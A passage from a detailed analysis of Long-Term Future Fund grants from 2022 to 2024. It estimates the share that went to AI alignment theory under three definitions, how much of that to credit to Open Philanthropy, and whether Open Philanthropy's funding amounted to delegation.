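His reading fits the terms better than Parikh's. Open Philanthropy limited its support to six months and made it depend on other people giving, and Zabel warned donors against taking the match as a strong endorsement. A funder that was sure the LTFF's grants were better than its own could have kept funding it. But this doesn't show that Open Philanthropy thought the LTFF's grants were worse, because it also wanted the funds to have other supporters and was willing to give something up to get them.

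The match's effect on alignment theory depends on how much of the money reached theorists. If the LTFF spent a tenth of its money on theory and Open Philanthropy's alternative grants included none, each matched dollar would have added 30 cents for theory, 10 from the donor and 20 from Open Philanthropy. If a tenth of the alternative grants had also gone to theory, only the donor's 10 cents would have been new, because Open Philanthropy's 20 cents would have gone to theory anyway. Open Philanthropy funded little theory directly in these years, so the first case is probably closer to the truth. The match could therefore have increased funding for theory even if it did nothing for longtermist work as a whole, provided the LTFF was funding theorists.

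## Finding the theory grants in the fund's records

The LTFF paid out about $17.5 million from January 2022 to March 2024, and roughly 8% of it went to alignment theory. The share is 4% under a strict definition of theory and 16% under a loose one that includes mixed projects and training programmes. At 8%, each donated dollar that Open Philanthropy matched in 2023 led to about 24 cents of funding for theory.

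These percentages are this reference's own count, because EA Funds does not separate theory from other research. Manifund's Trace database lists the fund's grants and tags them by cause, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the tags and that they may be inaccurate. Anyone who wants a theory total has to read the grant lists line by line.

Two lists record LTFF grants from January 2022 to March 2024. The first comes from EA Funds and runs to April 2023, a period in which the LTFF paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covers the next 11 months and reports 141 grants worth $5,363,105. The version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum includes the full table. Most entries give a name, an amount, a date and a sentence or two about the purpose. In the second list, the applicants usually wrote this description themselves,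 so it records what they planned to do, which may differ from what they did.

### Rules for sorting one-line descriptions

The count uses three definitions, each of which includes the one before it:

- *Narrow*: work on agent foundations (what it means for something to be an agent with goals), decision theory (what makes a choice rational) or a formal alignment agenda. A stipend to study one of these subjects also counts.
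- *Middle*: the narrow grants, plus other alignment research that looks mainly conceptual or mathematical and whose description has no mention of training or testing models. This comes closest to what alignment theory means here.
- *Broad*: the middle grants, plus projects that mix theory with experiments or programming, and programmes and events that support theorists along with other researchers.

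Many entries mention only "alignment research" or "AI safety research". All three totals exclude them, even if the recipient is known for theory. For example, David Udell's $100,000 grant in 2022 meets the middle definition because it was for explaining alignment research and doing conceptual work. His $80,000 grant in December 2023 doesn't count because it was for "technical AI alignment research" with a budget for computing.

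The total also excludes grants for general surveys of the field and for training programmes with no stated link to theory, such as AI Safety Camp. Each qualifying grant counts in full, because the lists give no basis for dividing it between theory and other work.

### January 2022 to April 2023

Twelve grants in the first list meet the narrow definition, and another 13 meet only the middle one.

| Grantee | Work funded | Amount | Definition |
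|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Natural abstractions: whether different minds arrive at the same concepts | $180,000 | Narrow |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Mathematical theory of learning agents | $100,000 | Narrow |
| Daniel Herrmann | PhD on agents that are part of the world they reason about | $64,000 | Narrow |
| Tamsin Leake | Formal alignment and agent foundations | $30,000 | Narrow |
| Matt MacDermott | Agent foundations | $24,000 | Narrow |
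| Johannes C. Mayer | Defining goals, wanting and abilities for computational systems | $24,000 | Narrow |
| Steve Petersen | Foundations of agency | $20,815 | Narrow |
| Alfred Harwood | Geometric rationality and decision theory | $11,000 | Narrow |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Retreat on decision theory | $10,000 | Narrow |
| Alex Altair | A framework for optimisation | $8,000 | Narrow |
| Iván Godoy | Study and research, tentatively on agent foundations | $6,000 | Narrow |
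| Viktoria Malyasova | Study of infra-Bayesianism, a formal theory of reasoning under uncertainty | $4,400 | Narrow |
| David Udell | Conceptual research and explanation | $100,000 | Middle |
| Magdalena Wache | Testing her fit for theoretical research | $62,040 | Middle |
| Charlie Steiner | How AI could learn human values | $50,000 | Middle |
| Nicky Pochinkov | Theoretical research on how models work | $50,000 | Middle |
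| Samuel Brown | How inferring goals interacts with maximising choice | $47,074 | Middle |
| Logan Smith | How rewards in training shape a system's values | $40,000 | Middle |
| Zhengbo Xiang | A research agenda on corrigibility | $30,000 | Middle |
| Andrey Tumas | Theory of interpretable world models | $30,000 | Middle |
| Fabian Schimpf | Limits of predictability | $28,875 | Middle |
| Jack Ryan | Evaluating an alignment theory agenda | $25,000 | Middle |
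| Matthias Georg Mayer | Finding meaningful concepts in computational systems | $24,000 | Middle |
| Liam Carroll | Explaining singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning | $8,000 | Middle |
| Anonymous | Assumptions behind alignment research and AI forecasting | $7,645 | Middle |

The narrow grants total $482,215, or 4.0% of what the fund paid out. With the middle grants, the total is $984,849, or 8.1%. The 2023 index of safety agendas lists the LTFF beside only one theory agenda, so it gives a poor idea of how many theorists the fund supported.

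Nine of the 12 narrow grants were for $30,000 or less, while Wentworth received 37% of the money. The LTFF awarded $195,000 to one new organisation for interpretability, more than it gave any theorist in the period. Some of this research cost more than the listed grants. Kosoy's $100,000 covered half of her stipend for two years, and MIRI paid the other half.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Kokotajlo's retreat was about Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds, a proposal that agents who reason alike may have grounds to cooperate even if they can never communicate. This is decision theory, but it is only loosely connected to making AI systems do what their designers intend. Removing that $10,000 grant changes the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Pochinkov's $50,000 grant matters more. The work is described as theoretical, but the count excludes his next grant,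 $71,695 for research on language models, as empirical.

### May 2023 to March 2024

The second list has only two grants that meet the narrow definition. Wentworth received another $200,000 for natural abstractions, now with a plan to build products that would test the theory. Cole Wyeth received $50,000 for a PhD extending AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, to agents that can reason about and modify themselves. The two grants make up 4.7% of the money paid out.

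Six more meet the middle definition:

| Grantee | Work funded | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Brown | How to avoid locking in values or being paternalistic | $82,298 |
| Viktor Rehnberg | Reducing risks from AI systems that learn to pursue goals of their own | $19,248 |
| Thomas Kwa | What goes wrong when a system optimises an imperfect measure | $14,880 |
| Drake Thomas | The same project as Kwa | $14,880 |
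| Roman Leventov | Review paper on systems that learn the wrong goal | $6,669 |
| Christopher Lakin | Workshop on the concept of boundaries in AI safety | $5,000 |

This brings the total under the middle definition to $392,975, or 7.3%. The share going to theory therefore hardly changed, rising slightly under the narrow definition and falling slightly under the middle one. A single debatable grant could account for either change. For example, adding Udell's $80,000 would raise the second period's share under the middle definition to 8.8%.

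The LTFF's monthly payments for theory, on the middle definition, fell from about $62,000 in the first period to about $36,000 in the second. Its total monthly payments fell almost as steeply, from about $760,000 to $490,000, so theory was not singled out for cuts.

The narrow work also came to depend on far fewer people. Without Wentworth, its share would have fallen from 2.5% to 0.9%. The fund paid for a dozen narrow projects in the first period, many of them short trials by newcomers, and two in the second.

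A shortage of money probably explains part of this. The LTFF raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022, and EA Funds estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year. The fund then accepted 23.7% of the applications that passed an initial screening, down from 50%. But it kept making many small grants for experiments, so the higher standard can't fully explain this unless theory applications were weaker or fewer. EA Funds doesn't publish rejected applications, so we don't know whether they were.

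### Mixed projects and training programmes

The broad definition roughly doubles the theory total. Most of the increase comes from a few programmes and research topics.

| Grants added by the broad definition | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| SERI MATS | $343,000 | $0 |
| PIBBSS fellowship | $280,200 | $103,822 |
| Modularity in neural networks | $223,902 | $64,002 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | $72,000 | $8,500 |
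| Applications of singular learning theory | $0 | $157,500 |
| Other courses and mentoring in theory | $18,200 | $0 |
| Other mixed projects | $33,119 | $90,520 |
| Total added | $970,421 | $424,344 |

SERI MATS, later called MATS, pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. The LTFF gave it $316,000 in June 2022 and another $27,000 for having managed the programme. The list describes the larger grant as "scaling the number of alignment theorists". Going by that description, it is the biggest theory grant in either period. Including it in the middle total would raise the first period's share from 8.1% to 10.7%.

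The participants' later work makes that hard to justify. The seven original mentors included Wentworth, but the programme had no fixed subject, and many participants turned to experiments. Of the 16 research stipends in the second list with a stated link to MATS, only Rehnberg's meets the middle definition, and one other, for Garrett Baker's work on singular learning theory, meets the broad one. The other 14 mostly funded work on language models and the insides of neural networks. If these 16 are typical, very little of the $316,000 funded theory, whatever the applicants expected in 2022.

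PIBBSS is a fellowship that draws on what natural and artificial intelligence have in common. Much of its work could be conceptual, and it is easier to defend as theory than MATS. However, the entries list the numbers of fellows and programmes but not what the fellows worked on, so the count includes PIBBSS only under the broad definition.

Modularity researchers study why neural networks divide into parts that do separate jobs, and how to recognise those parts. They study trained networks, but some of the work is mathematical. Lucius Bushnaq and his colleagues first received $125,000 to investigate where modularity comes from. Later grants to Bushnaq and Avery Griffin were for finding "formalisms for modularity", which sounds like theory. Another pair of researchers asked for a computing budget. Moving only the grants for formalisms into the middle total would make its share 8.7% in the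 first period and 8.5% in the second.

Alexander Turner's $220,000 grant is the largest debatable award to an individual. It was for a year's work on shard theory, a hypothesis about how training forms a system's values, and on interpretability in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. In this count, shard theory by itself belongs in the middle group, as with Logan Smith's grant, but Turner's project is mixed because it also includes interpretability. *Alexander Turner*, a separate page about the award, lists the focus area only as "Technical research", which doesn't help classify it.

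Turner's earlier grants show why the rules apply to projects rather than people. The LTFF gave him two grants for work that is plainly theory: $30,000 in 2020 to study why some AI designs would seek power, and $30,000 in 2021 to formalise how a system could avoid side effects. In 2023 it gave $115,411 to a team he led for experiments on controlling a model through its internal workings, which is not theory. Fund managers' reasons for backing him and Kosoy are more relevant to delegation than to this count.

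EA Funds had not yet paid the $220,000 when it published its report, so the totals below exclude it. Including it would raise the first period's broad total to about $2.18 million.

| Definition | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $482,215 (4.0%) | $250,000 (4.7%) | $732,215 (4.2%) |
| Middle | $984,849 (8.1%) | $392,975 (7.3%) | $1,377,824 (7.9%) |
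| Broad | $1,955,270 (16.1%) | $817,319 (15.2%) | $2,772,589 (15.8%) |

### Gaps and duplicates in the lists

The percentages compare grants in the public lists with everything the LTFF paid out, including unlisted grants. In the first period, 52 recipients of a combined $1.41 million asked EA Funds not to publish reports of their grants. The table has 261 entries worth about $10.03 million, but EA Funds identifies two of them, Turner's and a $10,840 workshop, as unpaid. Without those two, about $2.36 million of the $12.16 million paid out has no public entry, nearly $1 million more than the total of the private grants.

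The 8.1% above assumes that none of this money went to theory. If the missing grants had the same mix as the published ones, the middle share would be 10%. There is no particular reason to expect theorists to want more privacy than other applicants, so the true figure is probably near that range.

The second list has fewer gaps. Its private grants went to 13 recipients and totaled $529,819. The same adjustment would raise the middle share from 7.3% to 8.1%.

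Anonymous grants are less of a problem than private ones because the lists still give their purpose. About a quarter of the entries in the first list don't name the recipient, and one of these meets the middle definition. The second list has 25 anonymous recipients, with grants totalling $790,251. They include two researchers who were granted $53,400 to formalise disempowerment, meaning the loss of human agency to AI, and then use the definition to train and test models. This is counted as a mixed project.

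Vague descriptions are a bigger problem. Seven of the larger entries left out of the first period total $543,500:

- $120,000 for truthful and honest AI
- $96,000 for Garrett Baker's alignment research
- $80,000 for a year of full-time alignment research
- $70,000 for an overview of the field and initial research
- $62,500 for Ross Nordby's AI safety projects
- $60,000 for a philosopher moving into alignment research
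- $55,000 for work combining neuroscience and AI safety

If all seven were theory, the middle share would be 12.6%. One or two probably were, but it is unlikely that all were, because the largest, truthful AI, was also one of the headings in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for work on deep learning.

Unpaid and repeated awards can also distort the total. EA Funds recommended $13.0 million in the first period, about $840,000 more than it paid, and identified only some of the unpaid grants in its report. One was $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish's new organisation, Palisade Research. That grant appears again in the second list under the organisation's name, so adding the recommendations in the two reports would count it twice. Turner's $220,000 has no matching entry in the second list.

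Other awards appear twice within one report, once in a longer write-up and again in the table. Kosoy's and Kokotajlo's are easy to spot because the names and amounts match. A harder case is the event for winners of a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, which is ARC's problem of getting a system to report what it knows. EA Funds lists $72,000 for the event under Kyle Scott's name, but the write-up describes a grant of $54,543 to ARC. Both entries are almost certainly for the same event, so the count includes only the $72,000. The near-identical entries for Kwa and Thomas, however, look like two halves of one award, so both belong in the total.

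The second table also includes 11 grants dated April 2024, after the period officially ended. Leaving them out would put the number of published grants well below the 128 that the report's totals imply, so they are probably among the 141. The only ones that affect the count are $100,000 for Timaeus, a group applying singular learning theory to AI safety, and $8,500 for research on eliciting latent knowledge. Without them, the second period's broad share would be 13.2%, and the narrow and middle shares would not change.

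## How much of that theory funding to credit to Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy provided 45% of the LTFF's income in 2022. If it gets credit for the same share of the theory grants made from January 2022 to April 2023, it paid for about $217,000 of them on the narrow definition and $443,000 on the middle one. The share of this theory that would have gone unfunded without its money is less certain. The published totals are consistent with anything from none to all of it, but the evidence on how the LTFF ranked its grants suggests between a third and a half.

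### Why nobody can follow the dollars

If a fund receives $45 from one large donor and $55 from everyone else, and spends $8 of the $100 on theory, its accountant could attribute all of the theory spending to the large donor or none of it, and the books would balance either way. Tracing the banknotes wouldn't settle the question, because the managers could pay the theorist with another donor's banknotes and every project would still receive the same amount.

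Open Philanthropy's published awards to the LTFF don't reserve money for any research subject. Even if they did, an earmark would matter only if it made the fund spend more on theory than it otherwise would. If the large donor reserved $5 for theory, the managers could move $5 of other people's money from theory to something else and still spend $8 on theory.

One option is to credit whoever made the final grant. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which has figures up to the end of 2023, excludes Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total. This avoids double counting, but it sets Open Philanthropy's contribution to theory through the LTFF at zero by definition, so it can't measure that contribution.

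### Dividing the grants in proportion

The pro rata method credits each donor with a part of every grant, in proportion to the donor's share of the fund's money. If Open Philanthropy's share is 45%, its credit is $217,000 of the narrow theory total of $482,215, or $443,000 of the middle total of $984,849. At the LTFF's lower figure of 40%, the credit would be $193,000 or $394,000.

The 45% figure is for 2022, so the calculation assumes that the share stayed the same until April 2023. The LTFF approved about $286,000 of the middle total in 2023, so if the true share in those months was 20 percentage points higher or lower, the credit would change by only about $57,000.

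More seriously, Open Philanthropy's money covered only a quarter to a third of the LTFF's grants in 2022, because the fund also drew on older money. If all the older money came from other donors, and the same fraction applied to the whole period, Open Philanthropy's credit for middle theory would be $246,000 to $328,000.

For May 2023 to March 2024, the right share is even less certain. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* states that the LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and granted $6.67 million, which would put the share at 46%. However, the $3.1 million looks like that February's joint award of $3,150,000, part of which was for the EAIF. It also can't include the $3.5 million the LTFF received from the match. If the share was between 45% and the match's two-thirds, Open Philanthropy's credit for middle theory in these 11 months was $177,000 to $262,000.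 That would bring the total since January 2022 to between $620,000 and $705,000.

### What a smaller fund would have cut

The counterfactual method credits Open Philanthropy only with the grants that wouldn't have been made without it. If 45% of the money behind the first period's $12.16 million in grants had been missing, the LTFF would have had to cut $5.47 million. It didn't normally save from one year to the next, according to a 2023 guide for donors by Zhang and Parikh, so it would have raised its standard and dropped the grants it rated lowest.

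If the theory grants had the lowest ratings, the fund would have cut all $984,849 of them, because the total cut would have been much larger. If they had the highest ratings, it would have cut none of them, because it had $11.2 million of other grants to cut first. If they were spread evenly through the ranking, theory would have lost 45%, and Open Philanthropy's credit would be the pro rata $443,000. The first two results would be the same for any cut between 8.1% of the budget, which was theory's share, and 91.9%.

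The LTFF could also have made its grants smaller. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, wrote in the EA Funds report that it might make sense to pay researchers much less after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. If the LTFF had cut every stipend by the same percentage, theorists would have received proportionally less, but no project would have been lost unless its researcher refused the lower pay.

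### Where theory ranked

LTFF managers scored applications from −5 to +5, and the fund approved those whose average score passed a threshold. According to Zhang and Parikh, the threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by the time of their guide.

The first rise in the threshold would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022. In mid-2023 EA Funds put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had passed the new threshold. Together, the two steps would have removed about 57% of the early 2022 grants (28% plus 40% of the remaining 72%). A 45% cut would therefore have put the threshold between the one for early 2023 and the one that followed. This estimate is rough because the percentages are of grants, not dollars, and the 40% comes from a later set of applications.

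Theory grants became more common after November 2022, according to the decision dates in EA Funds' list. They should have become rarer if most of them had scored between 2.0 and 2.5.

| Decision dates | Theory grants (middle definition) | All published grants | Theory's share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to October 2022 | 11 | 164 | 9.4% |
| November 2022 to April 2023 | 14 | 95 | 11.5% |

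Theory's share of published grants rose from one in 15 to one in seven. The rise in its share of the money is less certain, because without Kosoy's $100,000 the later share would be 8.4%. More theorists may also have applied once FTX's philanthropic money was gone. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that theory was the lowest priority.

Zhang and Parikh's guide is weak evidence in the other direction. To show donors what their money would buy, Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and grouped them by how much money the fund would need before it could support them. He and Zhang then drew examples at random from each group, and Zhang blended these into 20 fictional grants. Only one, $85,000 for a computer science graduate to move into agent foundations, is plainly for theory. It is in the group that would have been funded only under the old threshold of 2.0. But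 the fictional applicant had already received a grant to learn machine learning safety and had achieved little with it, which could explain the low score regardless of the subject.

The closest thing to a test is the change in the LTFF's monthly spending between the two periods. It fell 36% overall, 42% for middle theory and 25% for narrow theory. If a 45% cut had reduced spending in the same proportions, it would have removed 53% of middle theory funding ($519,000) and 31% of narrow theory funding ($149,000). The narrow theory figure depends almost entirely on Wentworth's second grant.

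| Rule for crediting Open Philanthropy, January 2022 to April 2023 | Narrow | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Pro rata at 45% | $217,000 | $443,000 |
| Counterfactual, theory ranked highest | $0 | $0 |
| Counterfactual, theory spread evenly | $217,000 | $443,000 |
| Counterfactual, theory cut as in the later fall in spending | $149,000 | $519,000 |
| Counterfactual, theory ranked lowest | $482,000 | $985,000 |

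Only the managers' scores could show which theorists were close to the threshold, and EA Funds hasn't published them. Even the scores might not be enough. Zhang and Parikh explained that managers mainly tried to judge whether a grant would pass and scored less carefully when the answer was obvious, so a grant that scored 3.5 might or might not have survived a deep cut. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund: April 2023 grant recommendations*, a fund manager guessed that managers made explicit calculations for only 5% to 20% of grants, so most grants probably have no estimate of value to use instead.

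### Who else might have paid

These figures assume that nobody would have replaced Open Philanthropy's money. Any replacement lowers its counterfactual credit. If other donors had made up a quarter of the loss, the gap would have been 34% of the budget, and an even cut would have cost middle theory $332,000. If they had made up half, an even cut would have cost it $222,000.

Theorists had better alternatives for most of 2022 than they did afterwards. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the FTX Future Fund, which spent money from the exchange's founders, gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. It gave $1.5 million of that to Lionel Levine at Cornell for alignment theory, more than the LTFF spent on middle theory in all 27 months. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Zhang (2023) recalled that the LTFF was trying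 to keep its standard close to Open Philanthropy's in that period. If the big funders had similar standards, a strong theorist whom the LTFF couldn't afford to fund would have had a fair chance elsewhere.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counts five new grantmaking bodies since the beginning of 2023, but according to Zhang, no other institution had offered to cover the LTFF's shortfall by September of that year. The LTFF was also unusual in taking applications for almost anything at any time. Asya Bergal, its chair, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that she thought this had brought it grant opportunities that other funders never saw. She was probably thinking of applicants like a theorist who wanted a few months' stipend.

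Open Philanthropy might have struggled to fund the theorists itself. Bergal, who also worked there, estimated in the September 2023 discussion that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. Open Philanthropy had no open call for technical safety research at the time, and she described many of its grantmakers, including herself, as extremely short of time. Habryka expected that most LTFF grantees who applied there would wait months for an answer or be advised to try a fund like the LTFF.

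Replacement money therefore probably matters more for the grants made in early 2022 than for those made in 2023. Reducing Open Philanthropy's credit by a quarter for the whole period seems reasonable, but that is a guess.

### The operating budget and the other uses of the money

Open Philanthropy also gets credit for paying overheads, because every theory grant needed someone to process the application and send the money. The LTFF's fair share of these costs is about $400,000 a year, or $533,000 over 16 months, and theory's 8.1% of that is about $43,000. This raises the pro rata credit for middle theory from $443,000 to $486,000, if Open Philanthropy paid the overheads for all 16 months and not only in the year that EA Funds mentioned.

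Open Philanthropy should not get credit for all the theory, even if the LTFF could not have made grants without an office. The LTFF could have paid for the office with $533,000 from its donations, as many charities do, and made about 4% fewer grants.

However, if Open Philanthropy's earlier awards to the LTFF, like the match money, would otherwise have gone to its other longtermist grants, its net contribution to theory excludes the part that would have funded theory anyway. That part is the money it gave the LTFF multiplied by theory's share of the alternative grants.

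That share was probably small. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* puts Open Philanthropy's direct technical grants in 2022, excluding those for evaluating models, at $62.1 million. Its two grants to ARC that year totalled $1,515,000, or 2.4% of that amount. If theory's share was 2.4%, each dollar moved to the LTFF would have added 8.1 cents for middle theory and removed 2.4 cents, reducing the $443,000 to about $310,000. The true reduction is probably smaller, since ARC also tested models and the longtermist portfolio included much besides technical AI safety, although any theory grants not counted in the 2.4% would make it larger.

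More money might not have led Open Philanthropy to make more technical grants. Peter Favaloro, who made such grants there, wrote in an undated comment that a shortage of grantmakers had limited them too much over the previous year or two, and that his team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. If that was already true in 2022 and 2023, Open Philanthropy would have funded little more theory itself by keeping the money it gave the LTFF.

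### The sums beside each funder's budget

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* gives $43.4 million for Open Philanthropy's direct technical grants in 2023, again excluding evaluations. Adding a third of that to the 2022 figure gives about $76.6 million for January 2022 to April 2023. The pro rata credit of $443,000 is about 0.6% of that total, and the narrow credit is less than 0.3%. Even if Open Philanthropy got credit for every dollar the LTFF spent on middle theory, the share would be 1.3%.

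The $76.6 million is approximate. The analyst mostly classified grants by their titles and warned of errors, and Open Philanthropy's list records multi-year grants under the year they were awarded. Neither problem is likely to change the comparison much, because Open Philanthropy's November 2022 grant to CAIS alone was nearly 12 times its pro rata credit for 16 months of the LTFF's theory funding.

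Open Philanthropy funded more theory through its grants to ARC than through the LTFF. Those grants came to more than three times the $443,000 over the same period, so ARC would still have received more for theory if only a third of the money went to it.

The same $443,000 was 45% of what the LTFF paid its theorists. The LTFF's median AI safety grant was $25,000, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, so the money would have covered about 18 grants of that size. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, more than its total pro rata credit for narrow theory.

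## Testing whether this was delegation

Open Philanthropy left the choice of theorists to the LTFF, could have stopped its support between awards, and employed people who knew that the fund backed theory. The case for delegation is weakest on whether Open Philanthropy meant to fund theory, since neither it nor EA Funds has published anything that names theory as a reason for the money.

The definition of delegation gives four tests:

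1. Did Open Philanthropy leave the LTFF to pick the projects?
2. Could it withdraw if it disliked the results?
3. Did it expect the LTFF to fund theory?
4. Did it want theory funded?

Only the fourth test separates delegation from incidental funding, because almost any donor to a general fund could pass the first three. A donor that stayed when it could have left has accepted what the fund was doing, but it may have stayed for the sake of other grants.

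### The right to decide and actual control

People can hold the right to make a decision without controlling it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control "real authority". Shareholders, for example, have limited control over a company's board. Top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

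In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal succeeds, she picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. If only the agent succeeds, he proposes his own favourite, and she accepts it because she has no information of her own. His favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely their aims agree. Her expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of finding out, is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

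Suppose, purely for illustration, that Open Philanthropy had a 5% chance of finding and assessing a good small project by itself, that the LTFF had a 60% chance, and that *α* was 0.7. Open Philanthropy could expect 0.05*B* alone and about 0.45*B* with the LTFF's proposals. The LTFF would have most of the real authority even if Open Philanthropy kept the right to reject every grant.

If Open Philanthropy gave up that right, the LTFF would choose whenever it knew enough. Open Philanthropy could then expect *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*, or 0.44*B*, so its veto was worth only about 0.01*B*. A funder that knows little about small projects loses very little by letting someone else decide. Aghion and Tirole expect agents to look harder for good projects when nobody can overrule them, so the funder may even gain.

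Aghion and Tirole use "delegation" for any transfer of the right to decide, whatever its purpose. By that standard, Open Philanthropy delegated every decision the LTFF made about how to spend Open Philanthropy's money, including grants for biosecurity and forecasting. To have delegated the funding of alignment theory in particular, Open Philanthropy would also need to have wanted theory funded.

### Who chose the theorists

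The LTFF's managers had formal authority over its grants. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, wrote in the August 2023 announcement that Open Philanthropy's grants had come with minimal restrictions. The managers could even close the fund. In *Closing the LTFF*, the last managers wrote that donors had trusted them to spend the money as intended, so closing the fund was the right move when they stepped back.

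Open Philanthropy's staff had some power over the fund. Claire Zabel sat on the board of Effective Ventures' British arm, which was part of the legal home of EA Funds. She also met Parikh regularly to advise him on day-to-day problems and strategy. However, EA Funds mentions no theory grant that she or the board blocked or asked for.

Asya Bergal had more direct influence. She joined the LTFF in June 2020 and became its chair in February 2021. Two months later she also started working at Open Philanthropy under Zabel. So for more than two years, an Open Philanthropy employee assigned the LTFF's applications to its managers and reviewed most of their decisions. She and Parikh also reviewed grant sizes.

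The power to assign applications may have mattered a good deal to theorists, because their chances could have depended on which manager received their application. According to EA Funds, Parikh said in comments on the announcement that the managers disagreed a fair amount about which alignment agendas looked promising. In Zhang's September 2023 discussion, a manager said that some research projects excited one manager and struck others as useless.

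But Bergal was already chair of the LTFF when Open Philanthropy hired her, so it did not place her there. She did her LTFF work as a volunteer, and a fellow manager blamed some of the fund's problems on her doubts about whether that work was a better use of her time than her day job. If Open Philanthropy had been using the fund to support theory, running it would probably have been part of her day job.

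Bergal also could not have examined most theory grants closely. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and approved 263, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. One manager estimated that the fund's whole staff amounted to about one and a half full-time people. At 2,000 working hours a year each, they had about three and a half hours per application. By comparison, Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda for Open Philanthropy in 2016. With so little time, Bergal must usually have relied on the judgment of the manager who saw the application first. In Aghion and Tirole's account, an overloaded boss loses real authority in this way.

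### The managers' reasons

EA Funds published the managers' reasoning for only two of the 25 theory grants from January 2022 to April 2023: Vanessa Kosoy's stipend and Daniel Kokotajlo's retreat. It also published Oliver Habryka's reasons for backing Alexander Turner. Turner's new project mixed theory with experiments, but Habryka said he had much the same reasons for Turner's earlier grants, two of which were plainly for theory.

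Habryka disagreed with Turner's research direction. He had not been excited about Turner's attempts to formalise power-seeking, and was not very excited about shard theory. Yet he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the LTFF had made in recent years. Turner had done high-quality work within the directions he chose, and had found more of interest there than Habryka expected. Habryka wanted to reward research that showed he had been at least partly wrong, and thought this more important than rewarding work whose effects he could already predict.

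He relied mainly on other people's judgment of Kosoy. He had engaged little with her mathematical agenda and had found nobody who could explain it to him fairly simply. But he had good references for her, and her contributions to other discussions online suggested that she understood the alignment problem deeply. He guessed that her work would expose confusions and mistaken assumptions about machine intelligence, and help researchers choose between approaches to alignment. He added that he was deferring to others so heavily that he didn't much trust his own predictions.

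Kosoy's referees, whom Habryka did not name, therefore held much of the real authority over her grant. In a general account of its institutional donors, EA Funds lists its managers' specialised knowledge among the reasons an institution might give through it. For Kosoy's grant, the managers judged whom to trust rather than assessing the mathematics as experts.

Matthew Gray's reasons for funding Kokotajlo's retreat on decision theory were more practical. He wrote that such retreats are productive and cheap because the fund pays only for travel and housing, and attendees are interested in the topic for its own sake.

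None of the three explanations mentions Open Philanthropy or a need for more theory. That is some evidence that the managers chose theorists for their own reasons, but the sample is small and leaves out John Wentworth, who received more than any other theorist.

Open Philanthropy could have influenced these choices without giving instructions if the managers tried to guess what it would like. Parikh had talked with several fund managers who wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than he thought necessary. The Open Philanthropy grantmaker who evaluated EA Funds agreed that these managers were too deferential. So Open Philanthropy may have had some real authority that its evaluator did not want it to have.

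Parikh did not say whether any of those conversations concerned theory. If they did, the deference probably worked against theorists, since Open Philanthropy's most detailed statement on the subject was its sceptical review of MIRI. Other managers were less deferential. One said in the September 2023 discussion that Open Philanthropy's opinions played little part in that manager's evaluations, except on risks to reputation and in technical fields where Open Philanthropy had experience, such as biosecurity.

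### Withdrawal and expectation

Nothing in the published terms suggests that Open Philanthropy could cancel a stipend the LTFF had awarded. But it could decline to pay for later ones, because it had committed only to one award at a time and then to six months of matching. Losing that money would have hurt the LTFF, which had only about a month's reserves in July 2023. Parikh hoped the separation would make EA Funds feel less beholden to Open Philanthropy.

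By the time of the May 2023 award, the LTFF had approved all 25 of the theory grants counted from January 2022. Open Philanthropy gave again and later offered the match, so if somebody there knew about these grants, it seems to have had no strong objection to them. The fund's full report on that period already mentions the matching offer, so the report came too late to inform the fixed awards. To learn about the grants before making those awards, Open Philanthropy's staff had to check the fund's public database or ask.

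However, the fund had already supported theorists before Open Philanthropy's first known award to the LTFF. In 2020 it funded Turner's theoretical work, and late that year it gave Kosoy about as much as she received in 2023. A donor that read the fund's published grants before giving would have expected some of its money to go to theorists.

Bergal certainly knew, because she had seen the applications. She later included Kosoy in a short list of grantees she considered great. But her knowing was not quite the same as Open Philanthropy knowing. Parikh wrote that Open Philanthropy as an organisation had limited visibility into EA Funds' work, although a few employees, especially Bergal and Max Daniel, the chair of the EAIF, could see a lot of it.

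Bergal's two roles also created only a limited channel between the two funders. A manager said in the September 2023 discussion that Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating applications that the LTFF liked but could not afford. The two funders were still working out how to share such applications. Bergal included a disclaimer in her part of the LTFF's grant report that an LTFF grant did not make funding from Open Philanthropy more likely, and that a rejection did not make it less likely.

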